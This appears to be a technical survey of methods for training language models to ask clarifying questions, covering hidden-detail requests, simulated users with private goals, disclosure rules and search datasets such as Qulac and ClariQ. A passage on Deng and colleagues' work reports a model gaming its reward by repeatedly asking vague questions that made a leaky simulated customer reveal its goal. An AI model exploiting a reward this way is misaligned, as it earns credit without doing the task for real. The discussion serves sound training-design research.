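The method therefore tests how models cope with late information more than whether they ask for it. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score fell from 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when the information arrived in pieces. Models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep relying on their first attempt after the user had supplied the missing facts.

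A model trained this way might learn to revise its answers or to wait. It would have little reason to ask questions, because it would get the same information by waiting. To train the model to ask, a builder could change the simulated user so that it reveals a piece only when the model asks about it. The opening piece would then be the visible request, and the other pieces would be the hidden details.

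The study also checks whether rewording causes failures. The researchers gave the model all the pieces as a list in a single message. If a model can handle the original instruction and the list but not the gradual version, the rewording didn't cause the failure. Someone who removes details from a task can run the same check by adding them back to the visible request as a list. If the model then does worse than on the complete task, the rewriting has lost or changed something.

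### How much to hold back

If every training request lacked three details, the model could do well by always asking three questions. Pranav M R and colleagues prevent this by varying *k*, the number of hidden details. Across their 479 requests, each value from 1 to 15 occurs between 23 and 39 times, and the average is 7.9. The complete descriptions have between 20 and 45 details, so hiding the average number removes between 18% and 40% of them.

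Varying *k* doesn't by itself teach a model when to stop. During training, the program allowed one question per hidden detail, so the model never had to make that decision. When the researchers later let it choose how many questions to ask, with a simulated user who answered everything, it asked an average of 1.86 fewer than with the fixed number and recovered less of what was hidden. A builder who wants the model to judge how much is missing probably has to let it choose during training. The range of *k* also starts at 1, so training never includes a request that is already complete.

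LHAW provides some evidence on how the amount of missing information affects the value of asking. Pu and colleagues removed one or two segments from tasks in MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark, and ran five models with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table gives the share of requests that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | One removed | One removed, can ask | Two removed | Two removed, can ask |
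|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |
| Average | 50.5% | 70.5% | 39.3% | 72.9% |

Removing a second segment lowered the average score without questions by 11 points. The average with questions stayed about the same, so the benefit of being able to ask rose from 20 points to 34. This helps GRPO because attempts with good questions stand out more clearly when asking improves the result more.

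The comparison is rough because the groups are small, with 38 requests missing one segment and 62 missing two. The groups also contain different requests, which the team selected to get a planned mix of harmful and harmless gaps. The agents' instructions said that the task might be missing critical information. Without that hint, the agents would probably have asked less often.

Removing more detail can also turn a request into a different task, which the agent can complete without asking anything. LHAW gives the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34, which becomes a clear request for all users once the age range is removed. This happened to 18 of the 233 candidates with deleted segments, and the team had to filter them out.

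Very short requests can also make the practice too uniform. If the visible request is just "office move", almost any model should begin by asking what the user wants. The model gets less practice at spotting the one missing detail in a nearly complete request. Removing a lot of detail from some tasks and only a little from others gives it practice with both.

### Making the request sound natural

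Cutting words out of a sentence often leaves it ungrammatical, so the rewriting step has to repair the grammar and change the tone. Pranav M R and colleagues ask the model for a short, casual request that doesn't read like a list or a caption. They also forbid it to replace the missing details, since language models often fill gaps with plausible inventions.

These instructions don't always work. The visible request for the caution sign begins "An outdoor medium shot looks up at a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign", which still sounds like a caption. Length isn't the problem, because the request has 50 words and people in the same study wrote a median of 74 when they requested photographs like this one, though they had been told that their pay depended on matching the picture.

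The request mentions the shadows and reflections on the sign but not the horse and buggy, which are the most important hidden detail. A person would probably do the reverse. This happens because details are hidden in proportion to their weight, which gives the model practice where a question is most valuable but removes what users are likely to mention first. The researchers observe that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. A builder could have the splitting model also rate how likely a user is to leave each detail unsaid, and use both ratings to choose what to hide.

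People can catch some of these problems by reading the requests. Laban and Hayashi had a language model propose and check each version of their split instructions, then reviewed them all by hand and edited where needed. A set of 90 to 120 instructions took one to four hours, or at most about three minutes each. That is manageable for a test set but slow for thousands of training tasks. A builder with that many might review a sample instead and correct the prompt when a fault keeps recurring.

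Reviewers need to judge whether a request's wording is realistic separately from whether it is missing necessary details. The two annotators in the VagueBench study decided whether a query called for a clarifying question, but that doesn't establish whether a real user would have written it. A more direct test would mix rewritten requests with short ones from real users, remove the labels and ask people to pick out the rewritten ones.

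### What gives an artificial gap away

If removing details leaves a task unnaturally worded, a model can learn to ask questions in response to the wording rather than the missing details. It would then ask at the right times in training but overlook missing details in ordinary requests, which don't have that wording.

Broken sentences are the most obvious sign that a detail was removed, as with the spreadsheet values that had to be "in their cells". Stock phrases can also be a sign. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for writing vague queries suggests replacing "summarize" with "work on" and "translate" with "process". If thousands of incomplete requests contain "work on" and hardly any complete ones do, the model can learn to ask whenever those words appear. LHAW's "appropriate" and "specific" carry the same risk.

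The instructions that come with a request can also reveal that details are missing. In the image study, the prompt for asking questions says that the request may be missing details that matter to the user. A model that always sees this notice in training may not ask questions without it, and most real conversations wouldn't include it. Leaving the notice out of some episodes would show whether the model still asks.

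A builder can look for these marks by training a simple classifier to tell rewritten requests from genuine ones. If the classifier succeeds, the words it relies on show what to change in the rewriting prompt. Passing the complete requests through the same rewriting model would also help, so that its style no longer indicates a missing detail.

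## Giving a simulated user a private goal

A builder can also start with the user instead of the request. They describe who the user is, what the user wants and what would disappoint them, then write the user's short opening message. Whatever the message leaves out becomes the simulated user's hidden intent. Because the message isn't made by cutting words from a finished request, it is less likely to have awkward wording that reveals something is missing. The hidden intent can also include things people never put in a request, such as how they react to advice they didn't ask for.

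For the office move, the private part might contain:

| Part | Office-move example |
|---|---|
| Persona | A busy office manager in Lyon who writes short messages |
| Situation | The company moves on 12 May, and the staff don't know yet |
| Preferences | About 300 words, in French |
| Constraint | The text must not name the new landlord |
| Evaluation criteria | Any employee can tell from the text which day to go to the new office |

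The opening message is still "Write an announcement about the office move".

### Personas and preferences

STaR-GATE (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) paired tasks with invented personas to make 25,500 combinations. One language model played the persona, and the model being trained asked it questions without seeing the persona's preferences. Another model, which could see them, wrote an ideal response to the task. The researchers kept the conversations after which the model being trained assigned the highest probability to this ideal response, fine-tuned the model on its questions from those conversations, and repeated the process. After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

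Zhang and colleagues point out that STaR-GATE gives credit to whole conversations rather than single questions. If a conversation contains one excellent question and two useless ones, training reinforces all three.

In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) define each training task by a persona, an opening message and a hidden preference. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to expand short character profiles from an older dialogue dataset. Each expanded profile has a description, a situation, a hidden preference, and notes on which replies would please the user or put them off. One user is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She opens by saying she feels worn out and that someone is always comparing her with somebody else. Her hidden preference is for someone to listen without judging. If the model gives advice, her answers get shorter and she withdraws.

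The training set has 128 personas with 32 kinds of preference. Four personas share each preference but differ in personality and situation, so the model can't link a preference to one type of person. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the user for up to eight rounds and scores the conversation from 0 to 1.

The method's name stands for preference-batched GRPO. Ordinary GRPO often divides an attempt's lead over the group's average by the spread of scores within the group, which is a noisy estimate when the group is small. PB-GRPO measures the spread across all the personas that share a preference:

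$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{persona}}}{\sigma_{\text{preference}}}$$

Here *r* is the attempt's score, *μ* is the average score for attempts with the same persona and opening message, and *σ* is the pooled spread. Training reinforces an attempt more strongly when its *A* is higher.

With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied the user (a score above 0.70) in 63.8% of conversations with 100 new personas. Ordinary GRPO reached 54.6%, and a method that pools the spread across all users reached 38.5%. The paper gives no score for the untrained model, so these figures compare the training methods but don't show how much each one improved the model.

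They also provide little information about whether a model asks questions. The model is rewarded for satisfying the user, and one that always listened patiently would satisfy the design student without asking her anything. A builder who wants the model to ask questions needs preferences that it can't satisfy by being generally pleasant, such as the date of the office move.

### Taking the goal from grading criteria

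Preferences that a language model invents can be arbitrary. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the simulated user's preferences on the criteria that a benchmark uses to grade finished work. It trains a model to ask the user questions before a deep research agent starts. The agent searches the web and writes a long report, so a misunderstanding can waste half an hour of work.

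The team began with 50 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, each with a detailed request and a rubric for grading the report. A language model shortened each request and saved the removed details as "shallow" intents, much like the hidden details in the previous section. It then searched the rubric for requirements that depend on the user's preferences and can't be found by web search. These became "deep" intents, written in the first person, such as wanting the report to compare companies' strategies rather than describe each one.

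Another model turned the intents into questions with two or three possible answers and linked them in a graph, where each answer leads to different follow-up questions. In one task, about companies' involvement in AI, the user may care about market offerings or internal strategy. A user who picks market offerings then chooses between investments and products, while one who picks internal strategy chooses between company plans and staff training. Each path through the graph stands for a different user with the same opening request. The 50 tasks produced 371 paths and 2,347 turns of training conversation.

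At each turn, the model's question is scored against a target intent list, which contains the intents that it makes sense to ask about at that point:

$$R_{\text{content}} = \max_{i \in I_t} \cos\big(\phi(x_t), \phi(i)\big)$$

Here *x* is the question, *I* is the target list, and *φ* turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine measures how similar the question is to each intent on the list, and the reward uses the closest match. The model can so ask about the intents in any order, but it gets as much reward for asking about a minor intent as a major one.

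The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked nine questions per task. About 36% of its questions matched a hidden intent, and together they covered about 27% of the intents. The figures for the best competing method were 21% and 18%. (The paper defines these two measures the other way round in one place, but its results for shorter conversations fit this reading.) Luo and colleagues then added the answers to the request and gave the expanded request to four commercial research agents. Report scores on DeepResearch Bench rose with all four. The smallest gain was with Tavily's agent, from 39.4 to 42.1, and the largest was with OpenAI's, from 36.6 to 44.9.

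Part of this gain is circular. The simulated users' goals came from the same kind of rubric that graded the reports, so by asking questions, the agent was partly learning how its work would be graded. PDR-Bench is a better test in this respect because it pairs research tasks with profiles of real people. Its personalization score also rose with all four agents, by 0.44 to 0.81 points from starting scores of 5.3 to 6.6.

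### Keeping the goal out of the opening message

If a language model can see the private goal when it writes the opening message, it may reveal part of that goal. Wang and colleagues' simulated user writes a new opening for each pass through the training set. This adds variety and keeps the trained model from memorizing which opening goes with which preference, but an opening may still reveal the preference.

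Other information the model receives can also reveal the goal. In PB-GRPO, the model sees the persona as well as the opening message, and the paper lists only the preference and the notes on good and bad replies as hidden. The design student's situation ends with the remark that she wants space to talk rather than another list of things to do better. If the model reads that, it hardly needs to ask what she wants. In the office-move example, a model that knows the manager works in Lyon could guess that the announcement should be in French.

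The safest choice is to show the model being trained only the opening message. If the finished product will have access to a user profile, the builder can include one with the usual facts but without the preferences. The builder can also have a second model guess the hidden intent from everything the trained model will see. If it often guesses correctly, the builder should rewrite the opening or trim the profile.

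An opening message can also reveal too little to be realistic. Luo and colleagues' prompt for shortening requests requires the result to remain a proper request, with a verb such as "analyse" or "collect", because most people wouldn't ask for a report by giving only a topic.

### What the simulated user may reveal

A language model playing a user needs a disclosure rule, since it has learned to be helpful and will tend to volunteer information. VagueBench has one of the most explicit rules. For each hidden piece of information, the simulated user's prompt lists the subjects that a question must touch on and the reply to give. One user has typed only "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a place for a business dinner at around $120 per person. A question about budget, price or spending releases the amount, and the wording doesn't have to match because GLM-5.1, the model playing the user, judges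 the meaning. The rule has five parts:

- **Matching questions:** The user reveals a piece of information only if the question matches it.
- **Other questions:** If nothing matches, the user deflects with a random phrase, such as "I haven't decided yet" or "you decide for me".
- **Volunteering:** The user never adds information that the model didn't ask about, even if it is closely related.
- **Repeats:** Each piece counts once. If the model asks again, the user repeats the answer or points out that they have already given it, and the model gets no further credit.
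- **Combined questions:** If one question matches several pieces, the user reveals them all.

The last part encourages the model to fit several questions into one message. Luo and colleagues discourage this with a format score that gives full marks to a message with one question, half marks for two and none for more. Combining questions saves turns, but it gives the user more to read and answer in each.

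The table shows how a cooperative user and a strict one might answer questions about the office move.

| Question | Cooperative user | Strict user |
|---|---|---|
| Anything else I should know? | "Yes, it should be in French, and please don't name the landlord." | "No, that's all." |
| What language should it be in? | "French, and keep it to 300 words." | "French." |
| Is there anything the text shouldn't mention? | "The new landlord's name." | "The new landlord's name", or a deflection |

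The third question is the hardest case for the disclosure rule. It is fairly general, but a model that hasn't been told about the landlord can't be much more specific. If the strict user deflects it, the model learns that it's pointless to ask about restrictions, which agents already ask about least. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, where asking a diner about "any requirements" for the meal reveals only the occasion, not the budget or the private room. For constraints, it seems better to count a question about the category as a match.

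A simulated user's deflection can also be false, as when it answers a vague question with "no particular preference" despite having several. A model that often gets such answers in training could learn to keep asking questions after a real user has said that nothing else matters. Replying "Could you be more specific?" reveals just as little without denying that the user has preferences.

In IntentRL's second stage of training, a program checks each question before the simulated user answers it. If the question is too similar to something earlier in the conversation (a similarity above 0.92), the user objects that it is repetitive. If its similarity to the hidden intents is below 0.8, the user replies that it isn't important. If the question passes both checks, Gemini 3 Pro writes the user's answer. The objections give the model a cue to change direction, whereas VagueBench's deflections are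 meant to give no clues. The model also loses reward for irrelevant and repeated questions. Without these penalties, the share of questions that matched a hidden intent fell from 36% to 13%.

A simulated user who volunteers nothing also never corrects a mistake. A real office manager who wanted a draft in French but received one in English would probably say so. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, note that most work on clarifying questions, including STaR-GATE, ends the conversation when the model answers. They tested a method that requires no training and weighs the benefit of asking against its drawbacks. When simulated users could easily correct an answer to an ambiguous question, the method often calculated that asking first had no advantage. If a simulated user can make corrections, they should therefore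 carry a penalty, or the model may learn to answer first and rely on being corrected.

### How a cooperative user teaches vague questions

If the simulated user answers vague questions as fully as specific ones, training gives the model no incentive to ask specific ones. Deng, Li and colleagues ran into this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), where they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. Their tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses a shop's or an airline's software to help a simulated customer. After each of the agent's actions, the small model decides whether to ask the customer something.

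The reward is the information gain, which measures how much more probable the customer's true goal becomes once the model has the answer:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

*G* is the text of the goal, *L* is its length in tokens, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer. The model being trained supplies the probabilities, and staying silent scores 0.

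One customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers and pay with a gift card. Asking her to confirm that she still wanted the grey leather pair earned −0.05, because she had already said so. Asking how she wanted to pay got her to give the gift card number and earned 0.65, meaning each token of the goal became nearly twice as probable on average.

This reward depends on how the builder writes the goal. τ-bench's goals include personality traits, such as "messy, creative, outgoing", that are irrelevant to the purchase. The team had a language model remove these traits from the copy used for scoring and rewrite data fields as plain sentences, while keeping every address and order number.

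In preliminary runs, the team used τ-bench's standard simulated customer, which is instructed to reveal information gradually. When the model asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the customer responded by revealing the next part of the goal. The reward went up, and the model was soon asking such questions over and over.

Deng and colleagues replaced this customer with a strict one for training. It answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the model to be more specific. For testing, they went back to the standard customer.

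The small model that asks the questions was trained on conversations from the shop and tested on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over the two kinds of task, an agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.4% of the time without questions, 14.9% with the untrained small model asking them, and 17.8% with the trained one. Training also cut the number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%.

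These results don't isolate the effect of the strict customer, because the paper doesn't compare two models that differ only in the customer they trained with. It also reports no figures for the vague questions. The Qwen3-8B agent gained only 3 percentage points on 50 airline tasks, which is one or two tasks. But the problem is plausible for any reward based on recovered information, because if a user reveals the goal in reply to anything, a vague question earns as much reward as a careful one.

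Testing only with the standard customer also has a drawback. That customer rewards vague questions, so a model could have a high success rate and still ask them. Testing with both customers and counting the vague questions would show whether the model has stopped asking them.

### Users who run out of patience

Even a strict user usually answers every question that deserves an answer. Real people stop when they have had enough, which gives the model a reason to ask the most important questions first. Pranav M R and colleagues simulate this by drawing a limit, *p*, on how many questions the user will answer:

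$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}, \qquad b = 1, \dots, B$$

*B* is the number of questions the model may ask, which in training is one per hidden detail. With an exponent of 1, every limit from 1 to *B* would be equally likely. The researchers chose 1.5 by judgement so that higher limits are more likely. For the five hidden details of the office move, this gives:

| Questions answered before the user stops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
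|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8.9% | 16.4% | 21.2% | 25.1% | 28.4% |

The average is about 3.5 questions. The model doesn't know the limit, so if it asks about the length and the readers first, it may never get to ask about the date.

All 32 attempts at a request get the same limit on the simulated user's patience. Otherwise, an attempt could beat the group's average just because its user was more patient, and training would reinforce its questions even if they were no better than the others. In the researchers' tests, though, training with impatient users had no clear advantage over training with patient ones.

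The limit doesn't depend on what the model asks. A real user would probably lose patience faster with pointless questions, and a builder could imitate this by lowering the limit after each question that matches nothing in the hidden intent.

### Users who refuse, contradict themselves or change their minds

Some users keep talking but don't cooperate. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to play such users. GPT-5.6 labelled difficult behaviour in 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which users also reported what they were thinking, and then merged the labels into 13 behaviours. Six of these directly concern the hidden intent or how the episode ends, and a builder who uses them has to decide how to score those episodes.

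| Behaviour | Office-move example | What the builder must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by a hidden standard | The manager rejects the draft because it is too formal | Whether the checks include tone |
| Refusing to clarify | Asked about the language, she replies "Just write it" | Whether the language still counts |
| Adding requirements later | After seeing the draft, she also wants directions | When to update the checks |
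| Contradicting herself | She gives the date as 12 May, then as 19 May | Which date is correct |
| Asserting something false | She refers to a seating plan that she never sent | Whether pointing this out earns reward |
| Leaving early | She stops replying before the draft is ready | How to score unfinished work |

The other seven behaviors are insisting on something impossible, blaming the model for not guessing, switching goals abruptly, piling on restrictions, complaining without saying what is wrong, asking for too much at once, and belittling the model.

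Hidden standards were the most common behaviour in the sample, with 285 cases, followed by added requirements with 94 and refusals to clarify with 78. The sample doesn't show how common hidden standards are among users in general, but it suggests that the private goal should include them.

Phan and colleagues practised the behaviours in customer-support scenarios, where the simulated user has a record of facts and the company has written policies. A third of the scenarios call for no difficult behaviour. In the others, the user can withhold only information it has, and an impossible request must conflict with a stated policy. A judge bases 40% of the score on whether the behaviour appears, 30% on its timing, 20% on how natural it seems and 10% on whether it fits the facts. If the simulated user announces the behaviour instead of showing it, the score is halved.

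The team then trained agents in conversation with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 and tested them in eight environments with nine other simulated users. The agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. No people took part in this test. MIMESIS differs from GPT-5.5 in much more than the 13 behaviours, so the gain can't be attributed to users who refuse to clarify.

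When a simulated user refuses to reveal a detail, the reward may still depend on it. If the manager won't name the language but the reward requires French, the model loses points for something it couldn't have learned by asking. The builder can drop the refused detail from the reward. They can also make the user refuse the same detail in every attempt at a request, so that no attempt benefits from a more forthcoming user. Pranav M R and colleagues similarly keep the user's patience the same across attempts.

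## Taking hidden intents from conversational-search datasets

Builders can also take hidden intents from existing datasets for conversational search, the study of search systems that can ask the user a question before showing results. These datasets often pair a short query with several facets, which are different needs the user might have. In one dataset, the query "Neil Young" has four facets: albums to buy, his biography, lyrics or sheet music, and tour dates.

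The query is already vague, so nobody has to remove details and repair the sentence. The same query also appears with different facets, so a model can't memorize one answer for it.

### Qulac and ClariQ

The two main datasets take their queries and facets from the Web Track of TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems. The track used them to test whether a search engine could show varied results for an ambiguous query. TREC also supplies judgments of which web pages are relevant to each facet.

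*Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi and Crestani, 2019) introduced Qulac, short for "questions for lack of clarity". Crowd workers wrote its questions and answers in separate tasks. To write questions, a worker typed the query into a search engine, skimmed three pages of results and wrote six questions that a digital assistant might ask. Two experts removed invalid and duplicate questions and added new ones for facets that needed them. Other workers then each read a query, one facet and one question, and answered as if the facet was what they wanted.

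ClariQ extends Qulac. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a competition, and *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) later presented the full dataset. Annotators turned the keyword queries into requests, so "worm" became "I'm looking for information on worm". They also rated how much each request needed a clarifying question, on a scale from 1 to 4.

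| | Qulac | ClariQ |
|---|---|---|
| Topics (a query and its facets) | 198 | 298 |
| Facets | 762 | 1,070 |
| Clarifying questions | 2,639 | 3,304 |
| Exchanges with one question and answer | 10,277 | 15,226 |

ClariQ has 48 topics with a single facet, which can supply requests that need no question. It also has about 1.6 million longer conversations, but a program made these by joining two or three question-and-answer pairs about the same topic. Only 499 of the longer conversations involved a person replying to a trained system.

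### Clicks from real searches

MIMICS comes from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which sometimes shows a question and up to five possible answers above the results. Zamani, Quispe and colleagues (2020), in *MIMICS*, released 414,362 real queries with these panels and a record of how the clicks were divided among the options. (Two smaller parts compare different panels for the same query and add quality ratings.)

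MIMICS has no written facets, but a builder could treat each option as a possible intent and sample it in proportion to how often users clicked it. The clicks would provide evidence of how common each need is, which Qulac and ClariQ lack.

The evidence is limited, though. Only 71,188 of the panels, or 17%, received any clicks. Bing's algorithms chose the options, so a user who wanted something else had nothing to click. About 95% of the questions are the stock phrase "select one to refine your search", which makes them poor examples to imitate.

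### Turning a topic into an episode

Qulac and ClariQ already contain most of what an episode needs:

1. The query, or ClariQ's reworded version, becomes the visible request.
2. A program draws one of the facets as the hidden intent. As with the user's patience, all attempts in a GRPO group should get the same facet.
3. A simulated user answers the model's questions from the facet. The builder can give a language model the facet and a disclosure rule, or train one on the workers' answers, as in *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022).
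4. The reward depends on whether the final answer serves the facet, or on whether the exchange improves the search results.

One ClariQ request, from a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, is "Tell me about Obama family tree." The table gives shortened versions of the workers' answers to two of the clarifying questions for this request.

| Hidden facet | Do you mean the Time magazine essay? | Do you want to know more about Obama's parents? |
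|---|---|---|
| Find Time's photo essay on the family tree | Yes, please find it | Yes |
| Where his parents and grandparents came from | No, I need to know where they are from | No, I'd like to know about his grandparents |
| A biography of his mother | No, I just want information about his mother | Yes, but only his mother's biography |

Suppose the program draws the third facet. A model that immediately outlines the family tree would probably get no reward. If the model first asks what the user wants to know about the family, it learns that the user wants a biography of Obama's mother and can write one.

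The model would learn the same thing by asking about the Time essay, because the worker who answered "no" went on to say what they wanted. A poor guess would then earn as much reward as a sensible question. A stricter simulated user could answer just "no", but an open question such as "What would you like to know about this?" would still work for almost every topic, since each facet is a single short statement. These episodes are therefore better for practicing when to ask than what to ask.

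Some of the workers' answers are also wrong. In the last column, the person looking for the photo essay agrees to hear about Obama's parents, while the person interested in both his parents and grandparents declines. A language model that answers from the facet should make fewer of these mistakes and can also respond to questions that no worker wrote.

The model could also avoid asking by writing a long answer that covers all three facets, much like the varied results page that TREC wanted from search engines. If the builder wants questions instead, they have to either have the judge check that the answer concentrates on the hidden facet or limit its length.

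### Scoring a question by its search results

Qulac and ClariQ score a question by adding it and the user's answer to the query, searching again and checking the results against the pages that are relevant to the facet. One simple measure is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant page comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. A builder could use the change in this measure as the reward:

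$$r = \frac{1}{\text{rank}(x, q, a)} - \frac{1}{\text{rank}(x)}$$

Here *x* is the query, *q* is the question, *a* is the answer, and the rank is the position of the first relevant page. The second term is a no-question baseline, so a question that doesn't improve the results gets no reward.

A good clarifying question can improve search results a lot, but choosing one is much harder without knowing how the user will answer. In Qulac, the top result was relevant 19% of the time without a question and 50% of the time with the best available question, chosen with knowledge of the answers. On ClariQ's test topics, the top result was relevant 23% of the time without a question and 43% with the best one, but only 21% to 25% with the questions that trained models picked. These were small models from 2021 or earlier.

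The score also depends heavily on the search engine. One Qulac user wants to know how to do the sit-and-reach flexibility test. When the system asks "Do you want to know how to perform this test?" and the user says yes, the reciprocal rank falls by 0.75, as if the first relevant page had dropped from first place to fourth. Another user wants information on the mathematician Euclid, says yes to "Do you want a biography?", and the score rises by 0.93.

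Both questions fit what the user wanted. Aliannejadi and Crestani explain that their search method matched words, and "biography" probably appeared in the relevant pages. Comparing the two questions with a search engine that matches meanings might be fairer. For a model that writes its own answers, having a judge compare the final answer with the facet seems better, because this measures what the user receives.

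### Revealing the facet in stages

A later dataset, ClariMM, uses the same topics and facets for longer conversations in which some questions come with pictures. Ramezan, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Multi-Turn Multi-Modal Question Clarification for Enhanced Conversational Understanding*. They joined single exchanges on the same topic from an earlier dataset into conversations of two to four turns, and sampled 10,000 of each length. They then used GPT-4o to remove repetitive conversations and shorten those in which an answer revealed the facet too early.

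GPT-4o then rewrote the user's answers. The first had to hide the facet, any middle answers could hint at it, and the last had to state it in full. In one of the prompt's examples, the user wants to buy a red car, and the system asks whether they have a particular colour in mind. The user's reply is "I am considering a color, but I haven't decided fully yet" if it is a middle answer, and that they want a red car if it is the last.

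The finished dataset has 13,108 conversations. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 178 on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample scored 4.65 for revealing the intent gradually, but only 3.36 for logical flow between turns.

Ramezan and colleagues used ClariMM to train a model that ranks web pages. Its mean reciprocal rank improved from 0.53 with only the first turn to 0.59 with the full conversations. Some of this gain is built into the data, because GPT-4o had rewritten the first answer to hide what the user wanted and the last to reveal it.

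The staged answers would be a poor disclosure rule for teaching a model to ask questions. The user answers the first question evasively and reveals the whole facet at the last one, however good or bad the questions are. A model could learn to keep asking until the user reveals it. The middle answer about the car is also false, since the user has already decided on red. As with Laban and Hayashi's split instructions, a builder could instead release each part of the intent only when the model asks about it.

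### How search differs from requests to assistants

The people who typed the queries didn't write the facets, and the workers who answered were playing a role. Zamani and colleagues point out that real users may answer differently. The facets also don't show how common each need is. Drawing them with equal probability implies that a third of the people asking about Obama's family tree want one particular photo essay, which seems unlikely. A model trained this way could learn to ask questions when most people would be happy with a direct answer. ClariQ's annotators gave the Obama request a 2 out of 4 for needing clarification, despite its three facets.

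Search queries are also shorter and simpler than many requests to assistants. They stand alone, whereas requests to assistants can also be ambiguous because of earlier turns in the conversation (*Clarification Is Not Enough*, 2026). A facet usually describes what someone wants to find, not the conditions a piece of work must meet. For "office move announcement", the facets might be a template, some examples and advice on when to tell staff. They wouldn't include requirements such as a length of 300 words or a ban on naming the landlord.

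A model trained on these topics therefore mostly learns to find out which facet the user has in mind. This can turn into a guessing game, which the ClariQ competition's organizers wanted to avoid. In their example, a user types "Zurich zoo" and the system asks whether they want the opening hours. When the user says no, it asks whether they want to know how many elephants the zoo has, which happens to be right. Both questions are relevant, but few people would want to be questioned like this.

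ClariQ's generated conversations can also be incoherent. Workers answered each question without seeing any others, so when the questions and answers are joined into a conversation, the system may ask about the Time essay just after the user has said they want a biography of Obama's mother. A model that imitates these conversations could learn to ignore what the user has just said. It is safer to use only the topics and facets and generate new conversations.

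Because there are only about 300 topics, the test set should contain topics the model never saw in training. ClariMM's main test holds out facets but lets the same topics appear in training. When Ramezan and colleagues tested on new topics instead of familiar ones, their own model's reciprocal rank hardly changed, but that of T5, an older text-only model, fell from 0.53 to 0.39.

### Who still trains on these datasets

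Recent work uses the datasets mainly to train models to write questions or rank search results. *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) trains the open model Llama 3.1 8B on Qulac, ClariQ and two question-answering datasets. Given a query and retrieved passages, the model learns to write the clarifying question that the dataset pairs with that query. A second stage trains it to prefer questions that the passages support over questions with invented content, which should help a search system avoid offering something it can't find. But *RAC* has no simulated user with a hidden facet, and it assumes that every query needs a question, so the model doesn't learn when to ask.

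Imitating the crowd workers' questions may also limit a model. Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENT-CQ* that clarifying questions written by language models improved search results more than those written by people. This is another reason to keep the facets and let the model in training write its own questions.

Other recent projects that train models to decide when to ask use different data. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) mention Qulac and MIMICS only as earlier work. They generated about 10,000 training examples by having five language models answer each query and treating disagreement between the answers as a sign that the query might need a clarifying question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) is closer to the conversion described here. It uses reinforcement learning and a simulated user, played by GPT-4o and given the intended question, but its tasks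 are questions about tables, passages and general knowledge. None of these projects rewards a language model for uncovering a Qulac or ClariQ facet, so how well the conversion would work remains untested.

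## Recovering intents from later turns of real conversations

People often tell a chatbot what they wanted only after it has given them something else. A user who replies "No, I meant in French" is answering a question the chatbot could have asked before it wrote anything. The log of such a conversation contains a real vague request and some of the details the user left out. VagueBench also starts from real queries but removes information from them. Requests in these logs are already missing information, so nobody has to rewrite them.

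A correction also shows that at least one model guessed wrong. If the chatbot had correctly assumed that the announcement was for staff, the office manager would have had no reason to mention it.

### From a log to a training task

A builder could turn logs into training tasks in five steps:

1. Select conversations in which a later message corrects an answer or adds a condition.
2. Have a language model list every detail in the user's messages and note where each one first appears.
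3. Remove details that were already in the first message, that belong to a new topic, or that the user withdrew.
4. Use the first message, unedited, as the visible request and the remaining details as the hidden intent.
5. Give the hidden intent and a disclosure rule to a simulated user, and start a new conversation from the first message. The model in training writes its own answers, so the episode doesn't use the old ones.

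Suppose an office manager typed "Write an announcement about the office move", and the chatbot replied with a long draft in English that left blanks for the date and the landlord's name. The table shows what a task builder might do with her later messages.

| Later message | What the builder does |
|---|---|
| "No, I meant in French" | Keeps the language |
| "We move on 12 May, and don't name the landlord" | Keeps the date and the restriction |
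| "Too long, 300 words please" | Keeps the length only if she probably had a limit in mind before she saw the draft |
| "Sorry, it's 19 May now" | Keeps 12 May, which was the plan when she first wrote |
| "I like the line about the view, say more about it" | Drops it, because the draft gave her the idea |
| "Where can I order lunch for 40 people?" | Drops it as a new topic |

The hidden intent is now an announcement in French, perhaps 300 words long, that gives the date as 12 May and doesn't name the landlord.

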